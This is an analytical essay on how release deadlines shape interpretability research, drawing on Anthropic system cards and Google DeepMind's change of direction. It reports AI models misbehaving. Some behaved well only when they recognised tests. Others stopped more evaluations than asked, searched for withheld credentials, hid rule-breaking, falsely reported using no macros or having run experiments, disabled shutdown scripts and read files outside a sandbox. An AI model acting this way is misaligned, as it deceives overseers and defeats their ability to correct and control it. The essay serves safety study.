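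Reviewers' preferences may matter as much as deadlines. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to examine 617 papers on explaining AI models from the same three conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 19% were on mechanistic interpretability. Of all 617 papers, 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve, and 11% included a study with human users. The team suggests, from anecdotal evidence, that researchers avoid user studies because they are slow and expensive.

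They checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 22, which is accurate enough to support a difference as large as 77% versus 11%. The figures still need careful reading, because a new method can support deep research for years, and a paper without a formal definition may still explain a mechanism well. Moshkovitz and colleagues also say that their main criticism does not apply to research that aims at a scientific understanding of models.

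They complain that the field has produced methods faster than it has worked out what those methods are for. They consider the objection that explainability research must keep up with the rapid release of new models, and that building foundations on today's flawed methods could be counterproductive. They reply that this view of foundations is too narrow, because foundations can also be frameworks for future methods, with rigorous goals and evaluations. The objection suggests that the pace of releases can put pressure even on researchers who don't release models. A university group, for instance, may worry that reviewers will dismiss results on an old model.

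Some groups face launch deadlines, some face conference deadlines, and some face both, which could help to separate the effects of the two. Google DeepMind launches models and also publishes heavily at conferences. Anthropic launches models too, but it publishes much of its research on its own website, on a timetable it controls. University groups mostly have only conference deadlines.

If launches make research shallower, Anthropic and Google DeepMind should resemble each other more than either resembles the universities. If conferences make it shallower, Google DeepMind should look more like a university. Both companies did turn towards pragmatic work, as the launch explanation predicts, but they also share beliefs about AI progress and had the same disappointments with ambitious methods, which could also explain the turn. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic researchers publish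 at conferences too, and they appeared on 51 conference papers in the forum post's count.

### Research that never becomes a paper

These counts miss much research because it is never published. Delaney and colleagues list several reasons companies might keep safety research private. Some of it also makes models more capable, so publishing it could help competitors or foreign governments, and sometimes researchers don't want the trouble of writing a paper. Delaney and colleagues think interpretability is relatively safe to publish, unlike research on resisting attacks, which could help attackers. But an analysis of an unreleased model can still expose information a company would rather keep secret.

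Strauss and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's published output on generative AI fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. They cite a 2025 report by Heikkilä and Morris that the company might be deliberately publishing less for competitive reasons, and add that it had also taken on Google's Gemini product. Output also fell at Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington, so one company's secrecy cannot explain the whole decline. These figures cover all papers on generative AI, so they don't show what happened to interpretability.

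In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team to study how to control AI systems more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years. *A genealogy of AI safety* recounts that OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 after its two leaders left. If OpenAI published less safety research after that, the departures could explain it even if the company's deadlines and publication rules had not changed.

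Amodei said that Anthropic has published all its interpretability work. If that is true, Anthropic's papers and posts show more of its research than those of a company that withholds some results, and comparing what the two publish would partly measure openness.

Omitting system cards matters more for the question of release deadlines. Strauss and colleagues deliberately excluded them, and the conference counts leave them out because nobody submits them to conferences. Suppose a company team finishes five general studies and five pre-launch investigations of single models in a year. If the general studies become papers and the investigations appear only in system cards, a count of papers would miss all the work that launches prompted.

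A company's papers can also look shallower than its research. The company might publish a narrow finding about an old model but keep a general one secret because the general one would help competitors build better products.

Arb Research reviewed the safety papers and blog posts of 2025 and tried to include early-stage research. It admits that it mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that people can already write papers about. An ambitious project may have nothing to publish for its first year or two, so it can be missing from the record.

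## Interpretability work done for model releases

System cards include some research that counts of papers leave out. Anthropic's cards from September 2025 to September 2026 show which questions its researchers answered before each release, which methods they used, and which version of the model they studied. The cards seldom show which questions the researchers considered but put off, and they can't show how other companies work.

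### A model that stopped misbehaving in tests

Before launching Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic tested it on 100 "honeypots", invented scenarios in which a model working for a company can do something wrong for its own benefit, such as deleting evidence of its misconduct. The earlier Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of them, and Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none.

However, in more than 80% of the scenarios Sonnet 4.5 also wrote that it seemed to be in a test, and models that write this rarely go on to misbehave. Training might have made the model better behaved, or the model might have behaved well because it recognised the tests, in which case it could act worse with real users.

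Evaluation awareness also complicated outside testing. The model made unprompted remarks about being tested in 16.6% of the UK AI Security Institute's scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. Apollo Research, a non-profit, saw no strategic deception in its tests but could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the result. The institute received the model on 22 September and the card is dated that month, so it had at most eight days to test the model before the card came out.

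One remedy is to discard every run in which the model mentions a test and count the misbehaviour in the rest. This works only if the model mentions every test it detects. Anthropic's researchers therefore examined the model's activations, in what the company believes was the first audit of a leading model's internals before release.

The researchers began with an open-ended comparison of the model partway through training and at the end. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a copy saved partway through, then measured which components had become more active by the end. On the misconduct tests, several components for fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activity had grown most. For the honeypots, the researchers measured activations only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about tests could not explain the increase.

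A second comparison exaggerated what had changed since an earlier model. A language model gives each possible next piece of text a score, and the researchers combined the scores of two models:

amplified score = new score + *α* × (new score − old score)

Setting *α* to −1 gives the old model, 0 gives Sonnet 4.5, and 1 gives an exaggerated Sonnet 4.5. The exaggerated version mentioned tests more often and, in many cases, sooner. In some scenarios it mentioned a test when Sonnet 4.5 had not, which suggested that Sonnet 4.5 could be aware of a test without writing about it.

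When the UK institute asked Sonnet 4.5 directly to tell tests from real use, it did no better than its predecessors. Anthropic interprets this to mean that training had made the possibility of being tested more prominent in the model's processing, without making the model much better at spotting tests. Evaluation awareness then became the main subject of the audit.

### Turning the awareness down

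The researchers assembled 14 steering vectors, ten of which were SAE components with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". They built the other four from pairs of short texts. One of these was the model's activations at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" minus those at the end of "The following is a real scenario". They then reran the tests while pushing the model's activations in the opposite direction, towards "real". As a control, they did the same with ten SAE components chosen at random.

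| Test | Runs mentioning a test, without steering | Misbehaviour without steering | Misbehaviour with steering | Misbehaviour by Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the vector | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | — |

All the vectors made the model mention tests less often in the honeypots. The random components had a smaller effect on these mentions and never produced misbehaviour.

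In one honeypot, the model plays an assistant that has been sharing its company's secret techniques with students. A compliance scan is due, but a maintenance window would let it delete the files without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused, and its answer did not mention a test. When the researchers weakened a vector associated with testing, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. Discarding runs that mention tests would not have removed this case.

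The samples were small. If steering made no difference, a change from 0 to 8 prompts out of 100 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, but a change from 0 to 3 would occur about a quarter of the time. The effect of the strongest of the 14 vectors is also likely to be partly due to luck. But the researchers found a similar effect in longer audits, in which another AI model set up 50 scenarios and played the user. In those audits, steering mostly made Sonnet 4.5 more willing to go along with harmful instructions. Sonnet 4.5 did not start pursuing goals of its own.

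Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explained part, but not all, of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over Sonnet 4 on some tests. The share varied widely from test to test. On the honeypots, steering with the strongest vector reversed 8 or 9 of the 11 percentage points of improvement. On research sabotage, steering reversed only a few of more than 40 points.

### Other explanations for the result

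A vector for "this is a test" might also contain something about ethics, in which case turning it down would directly weaken the model's principles. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because the pairs of texts do not mention good or bad behaviour, but cannot rule it out. Steering might also have damaged the model's reasoning. In the example above, the model deleted the files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual for a model that misbehaves without steering. The comparison with random components is some evidence against this explanation, although a meaningful direction could do more damage than a random one of the same size. The researchers set the steering strength by trial and error, looking for the largest effect that kept the answers coherent.

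Two other results do not depend on steering. Before the final audits, Anthropic added a filter that rejected obviously unrealistic messages to the model. Evaluation awareness fell by about 25% and misaligned behaviour rose by about 5%, both in the direction expected from the steering experiments. The researchers also examined 1,000 unsteered runs of an earlier snapshot. In runs where the model had not mentioned a test, the activity of four components predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance.

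The researchers could not answer the deeper question of how awareness of a test leads to better behaviour. They suggested that it might simply remind the model of its principles, and left the mechanism to future work on circuits. The audit was still useful because it showed that Anthropic's tests could overstate how well the model would behave after launch. Anthropic recommended making such audits a standard part of safety testing.

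### What later cards asked

Anthropic used steering against evaluation awareness again for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and it addressed new questions in later cards. The intervals are maximums because only the release month is known for some previous cards, and others may have come out between two models in the table.

| Model | Date of card | Days since previous card, at most | Main questions about internals | Methods | Stated limits |
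|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | — | Does the model behave well because it recognises tests? | SAEs, steering, probing | Steering strength set by trial and error; mechanism unknown |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 65 | Why does it take destructive actions? Does it know it is breaking rules? Does it secretly consider tests and graders? | SAEs, steering, written descriptions of activations | Early versions of the model; no causal test of awareness of graders |
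| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | 63 | Does it know that its reckless actions are transgressive? | Interpretability analyses, including of hidden awareness of graders | — |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 24 | Where do its internals differ from what it writes? | An AI investigator using written descriptions | — |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 39 | The same as for Opus 5 | The same as for Opus 5 | Early snapshot; mostly transcripts already flagged as concerning |

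Anthropic published a card for Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June, shortly before Opus 5. In *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, an outside reviewer writes that because these cards are now frequent, the review focuses on what has changed. Frequent releases can evidently reduce outside scrutiny as well as the company's own.

The sections on model internals have also become much shorter, from about 26 pages for Sonnet 4.5 and 32 for Mythos Preview to about 5 for Anthropic's Opus 5 and 4 for its Fable 5.1. Deadline pressure might be the cause, but there are other good explanations. The Sonnet 4.5 audit was new and needed explaining, Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance, and AI now does much of the routine analysis. Fable 5.1's section also wasn't longer, despite the longer interval before its release.

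The change in method is more informative than the page count. For Fable 5.1, a Claude-based investigator read transcripts alongside descriptions of the model's activations written by a natural language autoencoder. It looked for places where the activations differed from or went beyond what the model had written. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups.

In one transcript, an early snapshot of the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and produced two strategies. It reported that the second "wins decisively" in its runs, although it could not run code. At that point the descriptions referred to "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". In another transcript, the model behaved well while supporting a dependent user over many simulated months, but the descriptions repeatedly referred to the conversation as something to be scored.

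Anthropic judged that these patterns matched those in earlier models and did not indicate significant misalignment. The section describes no steering experiment that would show whether the hidden content changed the model's behaviour. This sort of survey can cover many behaviours quickly and be repeated for every release, but it explains less about each one than the work on Sonnet 4.5 did.

Hidden awareness of grading was already a concern with Fable 5. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that summarises the card, about 24% of training episodes in coding environments with a high risk of gaming the grader contained awareness of being graded, almost always unspoken. The blog reports that this awareness affected how the model presented its work but not the code itself.

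### One day, then six weeks

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic added a review before most of its staff could use the model. Previously, staff could start using a snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. This time the model seemed so capable that Anthropic worried it might damage the company's systems. For 24 hours, only a small group had access, while specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel.

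One of these assessments was an automated audit with evaluation awareness suppressed. Steering had been a central part of the new research on Sonnet 4.5, and by early 2026 researchers could include it in a one-day review. Familiar tools let researchers do more in a short time, but James March's work on exploitation suggests that they may then keep choosing questions they can answer with those tools.

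The reviewers found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Staff began using the model on 24 February. Early versions then behaved in several ways that the reviewers had not detected. When a researcher asked one version to stop a single evaluation, it stopped all the similar evaluations running on the server. Others searched for passwords and access keys that Anthropic had withheld, and in rare cases tried to hide that they had broken a rule.

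Anthropic later gave several reasons why the review had missed the worst behaviour. Long sessions were hard to simulate, and the behaviour was so rare that finding it would have required many transcripts. Limiting access to a few people also limited the variety of tasks. Anthropic added that the 24-hour window "encouraged focus on the most blatant failures". This is unusually direct evidence that a time limit affected what a company's researchers looked for. But it concerns the whole review, not just the interpretability work, and a blatant failure can still have a deep explanation.

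The public card came out 42 days after staff got access. In that time researchers studied the destructive actions in much more depth. They took real transcripts from staff use, cut each one off just before a destructive action, and had the model continue it many times while steering it with different vectors. Vectors for calm, positive emotions made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Vectors for negative emotions, such as frustration and paranoia, and for careful or analytical personalities had the opposite effect.

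They checked this against runs without steering. On average, vectors for positive emotions were more active before destructive actions than before harmless pauses to think in similar transcripts, and vectors for negative emotions and careful personalities were less active. Because the two kinds of evidence agree, the result is less likely to be a by-product of steering.

In another experiment, the researchers took a session where the model had searched for credentials and amplified a component for unsafe and risky code. The model often stopped and refused, which was surprising because amplification might have been expected to increase the searching. This result would matter well beyond this model if it held elsewhere. Turning the component down also reduced the searching, because the model carried on by ordinary means.

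The researchers think such components represent both an idea and the fact that it is wrong. In some other settings, a moderate increase in steering strength made misbehaviour more likely and a larger one led to refusal. An auditor who tried only one strength could therefore misjudge what a component does.

A separate attempt to explain how training had changed the model's behaviour was less successful. The model cheated on tasks and acted without permission more often after the later stages of training, but researchers struggled to connect these changes to particular representations. In some cases, searching the training data for key phrases and commands worked better, and researchers found examples where training had rewarded closely related behaviour.

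Of the evidence in the cards, the one-day review and the six-week study come closest to comparing the same team and model under two time limits. The team ran quick checks in the one-day review and experiments on causes in the six-week study. The difference may not be due to time alone, because the incidents that prompted the six-week study happened after the review. The six-week study also took place before a release, so research done for a launch is not always limited to a last-minute description.

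### Explaining a model that is still changing

Researchers who want to finish by launch day have to start before the final model exists. Some of the analysis of Sonnet 4.5 used an earlier snapshot, as did all the internal analysis in the Fable 5.1 section. The results then have to carry over to the released version.

Interpretability findings from an earlier snapshot of a model sometimes don't hold for the version that is released. When Anthropic's researchers repeated the honeypot experiment on an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, steering raised misbehaviour much more than it did in the final model, in some cases above the rate for Sonnet 4. Anthropic also found that the effects of individual components in Mythos Preview often changed during training.

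Waiting for the final version would avoid this problem but leave less time to study the model. A company could reduce the trade-off by repeating the most important experiments on the final model and reporting any differences. Anthropic did this for the main steering experiments on Sonnet 4.5, reporting results for both the final model and the earlier snapshot.

Outside testing adds another limit, because early versions may not show everything a release can do. Anthropic reports that a partner testing Fable 5.1 saw it read files outside its sandbox, the isolated environment it was supposed to work in. The partner then found that Fable 5 had done the same thing in the same evaluation. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity, but wrote that external evaluators had caught this and other recent cases that its internal evaluations missed. It lists multi-agent scenarios and very long tasks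 among the areas its automated audit covers thinly. These gaps in behavioural testing also affect interpretability when researchers choose transcripts that the tests have flagged.

### How deep were the questions?

The three measures of depth separate the studies more clearly than their length or the date of the launch.

| Question | Share of the mechanism explained | Carry-over | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
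| Did Sonnet 4.5 behave well because it recognised tests? | One cause identified; later steps unknown | Similar effect in Mythos Preview | Steering changed behaviour in some tests but not in others |
| Why did early Mythos Preview take destructive actions? | Several influences on deliberation identified | Tested on an early version only | Unsteered runs fitted the steering results |
| Was Mythos Preview secretly considering a grader? | Hidden content described, without a causal test | Similar patterns in Fable 5.1 | None tested |
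| Did an early Fable 5.1 know that it had invented a result? | Hidden content described, without a causal test | Similar patterns in earlier models | None tested |

The first question applied beyond the model release it came from. When Anthropic repeated the experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview with three new vectors, misbehaviour again rose moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with misuse. Even with steering, the rate remained below the unsteered rates for Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The finding applies to more than one model, although all of them come from the same company and probably share much of their training.

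The section on evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview measures the phenomenon more thoroughly than before and repeats the steering experiment, but it goes little deeper, since it does not trace the circuit that the Sonnet 4.5 researchers had left for later. In the transcripts it examined, the model showed some form of evaluation awareness in 7.6% of its turns during audits, usually without mentioning it, and in about 0.3% of its turns during ordinary internal coding work. These measurements are useful for judging a test, and a team that repeats them for every launch might reasonably never find time to trace the circuit. The difficulty of tracing it could equally explain the omission.

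The questions about graders and invented results are shallower by two of the three measures. In one of the Mythos Preview cases, the model had instructions not to use macros, a kind of small program, but it used them and added an unused line to its script stating that it had not. Descriptions of its activations referred to fooling a checker. In the other case, the model deleted a test file, and the descriptions again referred to grading, but the SAE components did not show awareness of a grader. Anthropic suspects its SAE was too small to contain the right component. It also warns that descriptions can include invented details, so it gives more weight to ideas that recur across several parts of a transcript.

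A company may be able to decide whether a training environment needs fixing just by knowing that the model is trying to deceive the grader. It would need a deeper explanation to know whether the same tendency would remain elsewhere after that behaviour was removed.

### Tools that lasted beyond a launch

Some work done for releases grew into longer research. One example is a general technique for producing written descriptions of activations, which Anthropic used in the Opus 4.6 audit and again for Mythos Preview, when it promised to publish the training method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later published that method in their paper on natural language autoencoders, and these autoencoders then became the main tool for the internal analyses of Opus 5 and Fable 5.1.

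Work for model releases also drew on separate research. The emotion vectors in the Mythos Preview study came from a separate paper on how models represent emotions, and the personality vectors came from another. The six-week study would have been much harder if researchers had needed to invent both methods after the incidents began.

This exchange helps answer whether urgent and long-term work compete or support each other, which Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory leaves open. At Anthropic, they supported each other through shared tools. But the cards don't include how many researcher-hours the audits took from long projects, so they can't show which effect was larger.

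### When the public launch is not the deadline

Mythos Preview is also a partial test of what happens when a company loosens the launch deadline. Anthropic decided not to make the model generally available, mainly because it is good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and instead gave a limited group of partners access for defensive cybersecurity work. The card's section on model internals is the longest of the four whose length is known, and it includes experiments on general properties of the model's representations.

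That fits the idea that researchers do deeper work when they don't have to prepare for a normal launch, but the card does not say whether the decision gave them more time or when Anthropic made it. The timing matters because researchers may have planned their experiments before they knew about the decision. The model's severe incidents also gave them an urgent reason to investigate causes. The partners still received the model, and the card still had a publication date.

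The 24-hour review added a deadline before any public release. Keeping a model inside the company can therefore remove the public release deadline but create another, because staff are waiting to use the model. Internal use also gave researchers weeks of real sessions in which rare behaviour could appear, which the one-day review lacked. Anthropic plans to repeat the review for future models, with practice runs on earlier snapshots and more tests in realistic coding environments.

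## How researchers explain their choice of problems

System cards list the analyses a team ran before a launch but rarely include the reasons for choosing them. Several researchers have explained their choices in blog posts, talks and interviews. Many of them feel short of time, but they usually worry about when dangerously capable AI will arrive rather than about the next product launch.

### Why Google DeepMind's team changed course

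Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave three reasons in its December 2025 account for no longer trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Models had started to behave in ways worth studying, such as evaluation awareness, which researchers had predicted for years but hardly seen before 2025. Ambitious work, including the team's own, had made disappointing progress. And existing techniques worked poorly on the behaviour that now mattered most, which was large models reasoning at length and using software tools.

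One cause of the disappointment was self-repair. When researchers switch off one part of a network, other parts can compensate, which makes the experiment a misleading guide to what that part did. Another cause was the time the team had spent on sparse autoencoders. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that he had learned little in the first half of 2024. The team kept improving a score for how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt a model's activations, without knowing what a better score would allow anyone to do.

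The team now starts from a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help make advanced AI safe. It then looks for a proxy task on which success would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to that goal. A lie-detection task would fall short if a detector could get a perfect score by catching only blatant admissions such as "I should lie now". That detector would still miss strategic deception, so researchers could learn little about future models from its score.

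Two of the team's examples show that work of this kind can be shallow or deep. In the first, researchers asked why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, even when it had been instructed to allow the shutdown. They read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused, because it could not both finish its maths problems and comply. They ended the investigation after adding an instruction that shutdown took absolute priority, which made the model always comply.

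A prediction based on the Google DeepMind researchers' explanation came true, but they did not look for the mechanism inside the model. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. The answer is therefore fairly shallow by two of the three measures. Google DeepMind doesn't mention a deadline in connection with it. The researchers stopped early because they follow "method minimalism", a rule of trying the simplest method first and moving to harder ones only if it fails.

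In the second example, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, two researchers whom the team supervised, asked what a model learns when a company trains it to reason. They compared a reasoning model with its base model, the version before that training. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the model backtracks to go over its work. The base model was also decent at backtracking if someone supplied the "Wait", so they guessed that training mainly teaches a model when to backtrack. To test this, they let the base model write and used the reasoning model only to tell it when to backtrack. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. Their question was about a whole type of training, and they devised the task only after they had the idea.

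The team wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and it gives extra weight to the possibility that AI with human-level general abilities will arrive in two to five years. It also thinks that research with frequent feedback makes faster progress, and that this would be true even if such AI were 20 years away. The team considers either reason enough to justify much of what it does. If that is right, it would make similar choices without release deadlines.

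### A two-week limit on exploration

The team still lets researchers follow their curiosity, but for a fixed period. Every few days they stop to ask whether they have found anything interesting. At the end, ideally after two weeks, they look for a proxy task that would confirm what they think they've found. Those who can't find one may have one extension, also of fixed length, and should then try something else.

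The limit applies to each approach rather than to the whole problem, so a researcher could spend a year on one hard problem by trying a new approach every two weeks. It disadvantages approaches that take several months to show any sign of working. The team accepts that some research, such as designing new kinds of network, needs longer. It also says that the right length depends on how slow and expensive the experiments are and how many people are involved, but it doesn't mention launch dates.

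A Google DeepMind team raises the objection that it is choosing quick wins over breakthroughs, and answers, "We think this might be true!" Its members disagree about how much undirected research to do, and they want some of the field to keep doing it. They still think the average researcher should become more pragmatic, because many researchers most enjoy curiosity-driven work and so too many choose it. The weak point in this argument is its estimate of how researchers currently spend their time. The team says it is fair to question whether ambitious reverse-engineering is really overcrowded, and finds it hard to tell.

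The team also denies that it changed direction because it needed to prove itself useful to Google. It says it has a lot of autonomy, and points out that people outside the big AI companies had argued for a similar approach. The second point is better evidence because anyone can check it. However, the team has also done work connected to a release. It searched transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's training for strange behaviour and signs of evaluation awareness, and the model's safety report briefly discussed the results. The team describes this as a promising area to explore, so the project could serve both its curiosity and the company's needs.

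### Looser exploration at Anthropic

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic explores with fewer rules. In the Niskanen Center's *AI psychology with Jack Lindsey*, he describes leading a "model psych" team within the larger interpretability group. MATS's fellowship profile, *Jack Lindsey*, lists introspection, personas and representations of emotion among the team's subjects, and says the team uses the same techniques to audit Anthropic's products. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory implies that different people should do the audits and the open-ended research, but this team does both.

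Google DeepMind's post describes how the team works, partly from Lindsey's account. The researchers choose an interesting question or behaviour and try many tools on it until they understand it. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not very helpful along the way. Even the steering work in the Sonnet 4.5 audit began with someone wondering what would happen if the model thought it was in real use.

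The "assistant persona" project, led by Christina Lu under Lindsey's supervision, began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?" Companies train a language model to answer as a helpful assistant, but it can also write as many other characters. The researchers tried things for a month or two without a clear goal. Then they noticed that the main direction along which the model's activations varied seemed to represent how much the model was acting as the assistant. They could now test whether holding the model at the assistant end would make it harder to trick into breaking its rules and less inclined to flatter users, without making it less capable.

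A strict two-week limit might have ended the project, because the researchers needed one to two months and a single two-week extension would have given them four weeks in total. Google DeepMind accepts that the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had tried to choose proxy tasks at the start. It thinks Lindsey's team can safely explore for longer because its members have good judgement about which leads to follow, are among the first to examine new models, and have private data such as training transcripts. Someone who looks inside a model that nobody has studied is likely to find something, so there is less need to give up quickly.

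Releases can give researchers more freedom as well as less time. Every new model brings unexplored behaviour, and the people who see it first can explore without a fixed goal. This also draws them towards whatever is newest. Google DeepMind advises researchers to look for neglected subjects, and thinks it is much easier to make an impact on reasoning models than on sparse autoencoders, which many people have already studied. If launches come faster than researchers can follow up their discoveries, they may keep moving to the next model, even if no manager sets a deadline, and never test whether the last finding carries over.

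### The case for understanding that lasts

Leo Gao, who studies interpretability at OpenAI, defended the ambitious approach in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), published within a week of Google DeepMind's announcement. Gao compares pragmatic research to looking for a software bug by printing a few values at a time. Each printout reveals a little, and the overall picture may be misleading. A debugger, which lets a programmer inspect the computation itself, can show all at once how many assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks this matters most when outward behaviour can't settle a question, such as whether a model is secretly working against its developers.

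Gao also expects future AI to look very different from current models. People who don't understand why a safety method works can't judge which changes would break it, so they may get no warning before it fails. The risk that current methods won't carry over to future models is the clearest reason to worry about a move towards pragmatic research. Faster launches strengthen this concern because they shorten the time before the next change.

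Google DeepMind's main complaint was that ambitious research gave people too little feedback to know whether they were making progress. Gao replies that researchers can test a proposed circuit by replacing the activity of everything outside it with an average value and checking whether the behaviour persists. A circuit published in 2022 for one simple behaviour included more than two dozen attention heads (parts of a network that move information between words) with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels in total. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons.

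The comparison is not quite fair, because the team trained small new models to be easy to understand, while the earlier researchers studied an existing one. Gao acknowledges this, and also that the method can't scale up to the leading models. On the strictest tests anyone has proposed, every current technique scores zero. Gao also sees an incentive problem, because a researcher who passes a harder test may end up with a circuit that looks no more impressive than an older one, so few people want to write that paper. This would push researchers towards shallower work even without company launches.

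One commenter on Gao's post doubted that full understanding is possible, because AI systems contain too much detail for any person to hold in mind. The commenter saw little reason to call the work ambitious if it aims only for more reliable answers than pragmatic methods give. Another commenter would call a line of research promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Google DeepMind also wants results within about ten years, so the two sides' time horizons are closer than the labels "ambitious" and "pragmatic" suggest. They differ more on how soon a project should show progress.

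Gao was giving a personal opinion, but OpenAI supported this research while launching models, so a release cycle doesn't rule out ambitious work.

### Breakthroughs that nobody planned

In the comments on Google DeepMind's post, Richard Ngo objected more broadly to choosing research by its expected impact. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world, especially before they had worked out their theories. Ngo asked readers to imagine the two considering only plans they thought would work within ten years. By this reasoning, even a ten-year horizon is harmful, and removing release deadlines would not help much.

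Ngo suspects that the habit spread with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Some earlier researchers had hoped to understand intelligence at a fundamental level and later gave up. Ngo fears that younger researchers will give up without learning that they could have tried.

Rohin Shah, whom the post thanks for many long discussions behind its ideas, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller improvements, and that many people believe these can substantially reduce the risks of AI. Ngo then distinguished between research meant to persuade politicians, engineering meant to make models safer, and science that might explain something fundamental about intelligence. Ambitious interpretability had aimed for science, but Ngo thought pragmatic interpretability aimed for engineering and might drift into persuasion.

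Shah pointed out that Ngo's "engineering" would include much of what universities call science. They still disagreed about how much to expect from methods that nobody fully understands. Ngo thinks relying on such methods would make safety depend on "getting lucky", while Shah expects their combined benefit to be substantial, even though some of the work could backfire.

Some evidence suggests that researchers choose experiments for their persuasive effect. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that an experiment on blackmail by AI models was meant to produce something vivid to describe to policymakers. This was a safety experiment rather than interpretability research, but it shows how researchers can design a project to persuade an audience even when no launch is involved.

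The successes of Newton and Darwin are weak evidence for how much undirected research to fund. Like the TRACES study, an argument based on them leaves out everyone who followed their curiosity and found nothing. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) gives a more useful example. By the early seventeenth century, the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were making lenses for spectacles. When Galileo heard about the Dutch spyglass, he built his own and improved its magnification from threefold to twentyfold. The Venetian Senate doubled his salary because the instrument could spot distant ships. He then pointed it at the sky, where it had no practical use, and saw Jupiter's moons.

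When a reader objected that Galileo was already trying to settle questions about the planets, Bau agreed and revised the essay. The corrected story is good evidence for deep research that uses practical tools, but weaker evidence for aimless curiosity. It also depends on Galileo having had time left to study the sky. Bau, who runs an academic lab, divides interpretability into detecting deception, helping people learn from AI, and asking what thinking is. Bau expects the pragmatic turn to bring more work on deception, but considers helping people learn the most important of the three.

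### When scores decide what survives

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger yogesh argues that it is hard to pursue understanding and better scores at the same time, because researchers who study a model's internals have extra work but compete on the same tasks as people who just change the prompt. In this view, only projects that beat the simple methods survive, whether or not the work explains anything.

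Some invented numbers show how strong this selection could be. Suppose a team starts 100 projects, of which 20 would explain a mechanism and 80 would not. If 10% of the explanatory projects and 30% of the others beat the simple methods, 2 and 24 of them survive. The explanatory share falls from 20% to about 8%:

2 / (2 + 24) ≈ 0.08

Selection toward shallow questions can occur even if nobody prefers them. It would occur without a launch date, but a launch date would make it stronger if explanatory projects take longer to produce results.

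Google DeepMind's interpretability team asks researchers who propose a new method to show that it beats simple ones. Researchers who offer an explanation need only make a surprising prediction and show that it comes true, as Venhoff and Arcuschin did. That rule would protect good explanations if the team applied it consistently. But the team also says that interpretability contributes to safety mostly through methods, and that an explanation counts as a contribution only if it is relevant to safety. By those standards, the grammar research that university groups publish would be hard to count as a contribution.

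yogesh gives natural language autoencoders as an example of a tool that falls short on both counts. Researchers can't tell which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may include thoughts the model never had. The first criticism is right about understanding. The second is less damaging for an audit, since Anthropic already treats single descriptions with caution.

In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025), Jacob Steinhardt tries to combine the pragmatic and ambitious approaches. He thinks pragmatic researchers pay too little attention to how a network builds complex ideas from simpler ones, but he also thinks the ambitious goal feels indirect and may be impossible. He proposes training an AI assistant on a task it can do well only by learning about another model's internals, such as predicting what will happen if someone alters them.

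In Steinhardt's example, one part of the assistant compresses a model's activations into a short, readable list of concepts. A second part receives only that list and uses it to answer questions, which keeps the answers connected to the activations. If the method works, researchers could get detailed answers about a new model quickly, and those facing a launch date would have to give up less depth for speed. But most of the understanding might stay inside the assistant, another large network that people would have to interpret.

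### Amodei on how much time is enough

In 2025 Amodei set Anthropic a target of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. This was at least three years earlier than his own forecast of 5 to 10 years for a reliable diagnostic tool. The two standards are not identical, but the target was ambitious. He justified it by describing a race between interpretability and the growing intelligence of models. A team with a target like this has good reason to prefer work that produces results soon, though the date comes from a forecast about AI and not from a launch schedule.

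He also gave a commercial reason. Anthropic would try to use interpretability to win customers in industries that need explanations for decisions, such as mortgage lending, where the law sometimes requires them. He mentioned releases only once in his advice to researchers, when he complained that interpretability got less attention than the "constant deluge of model releases".

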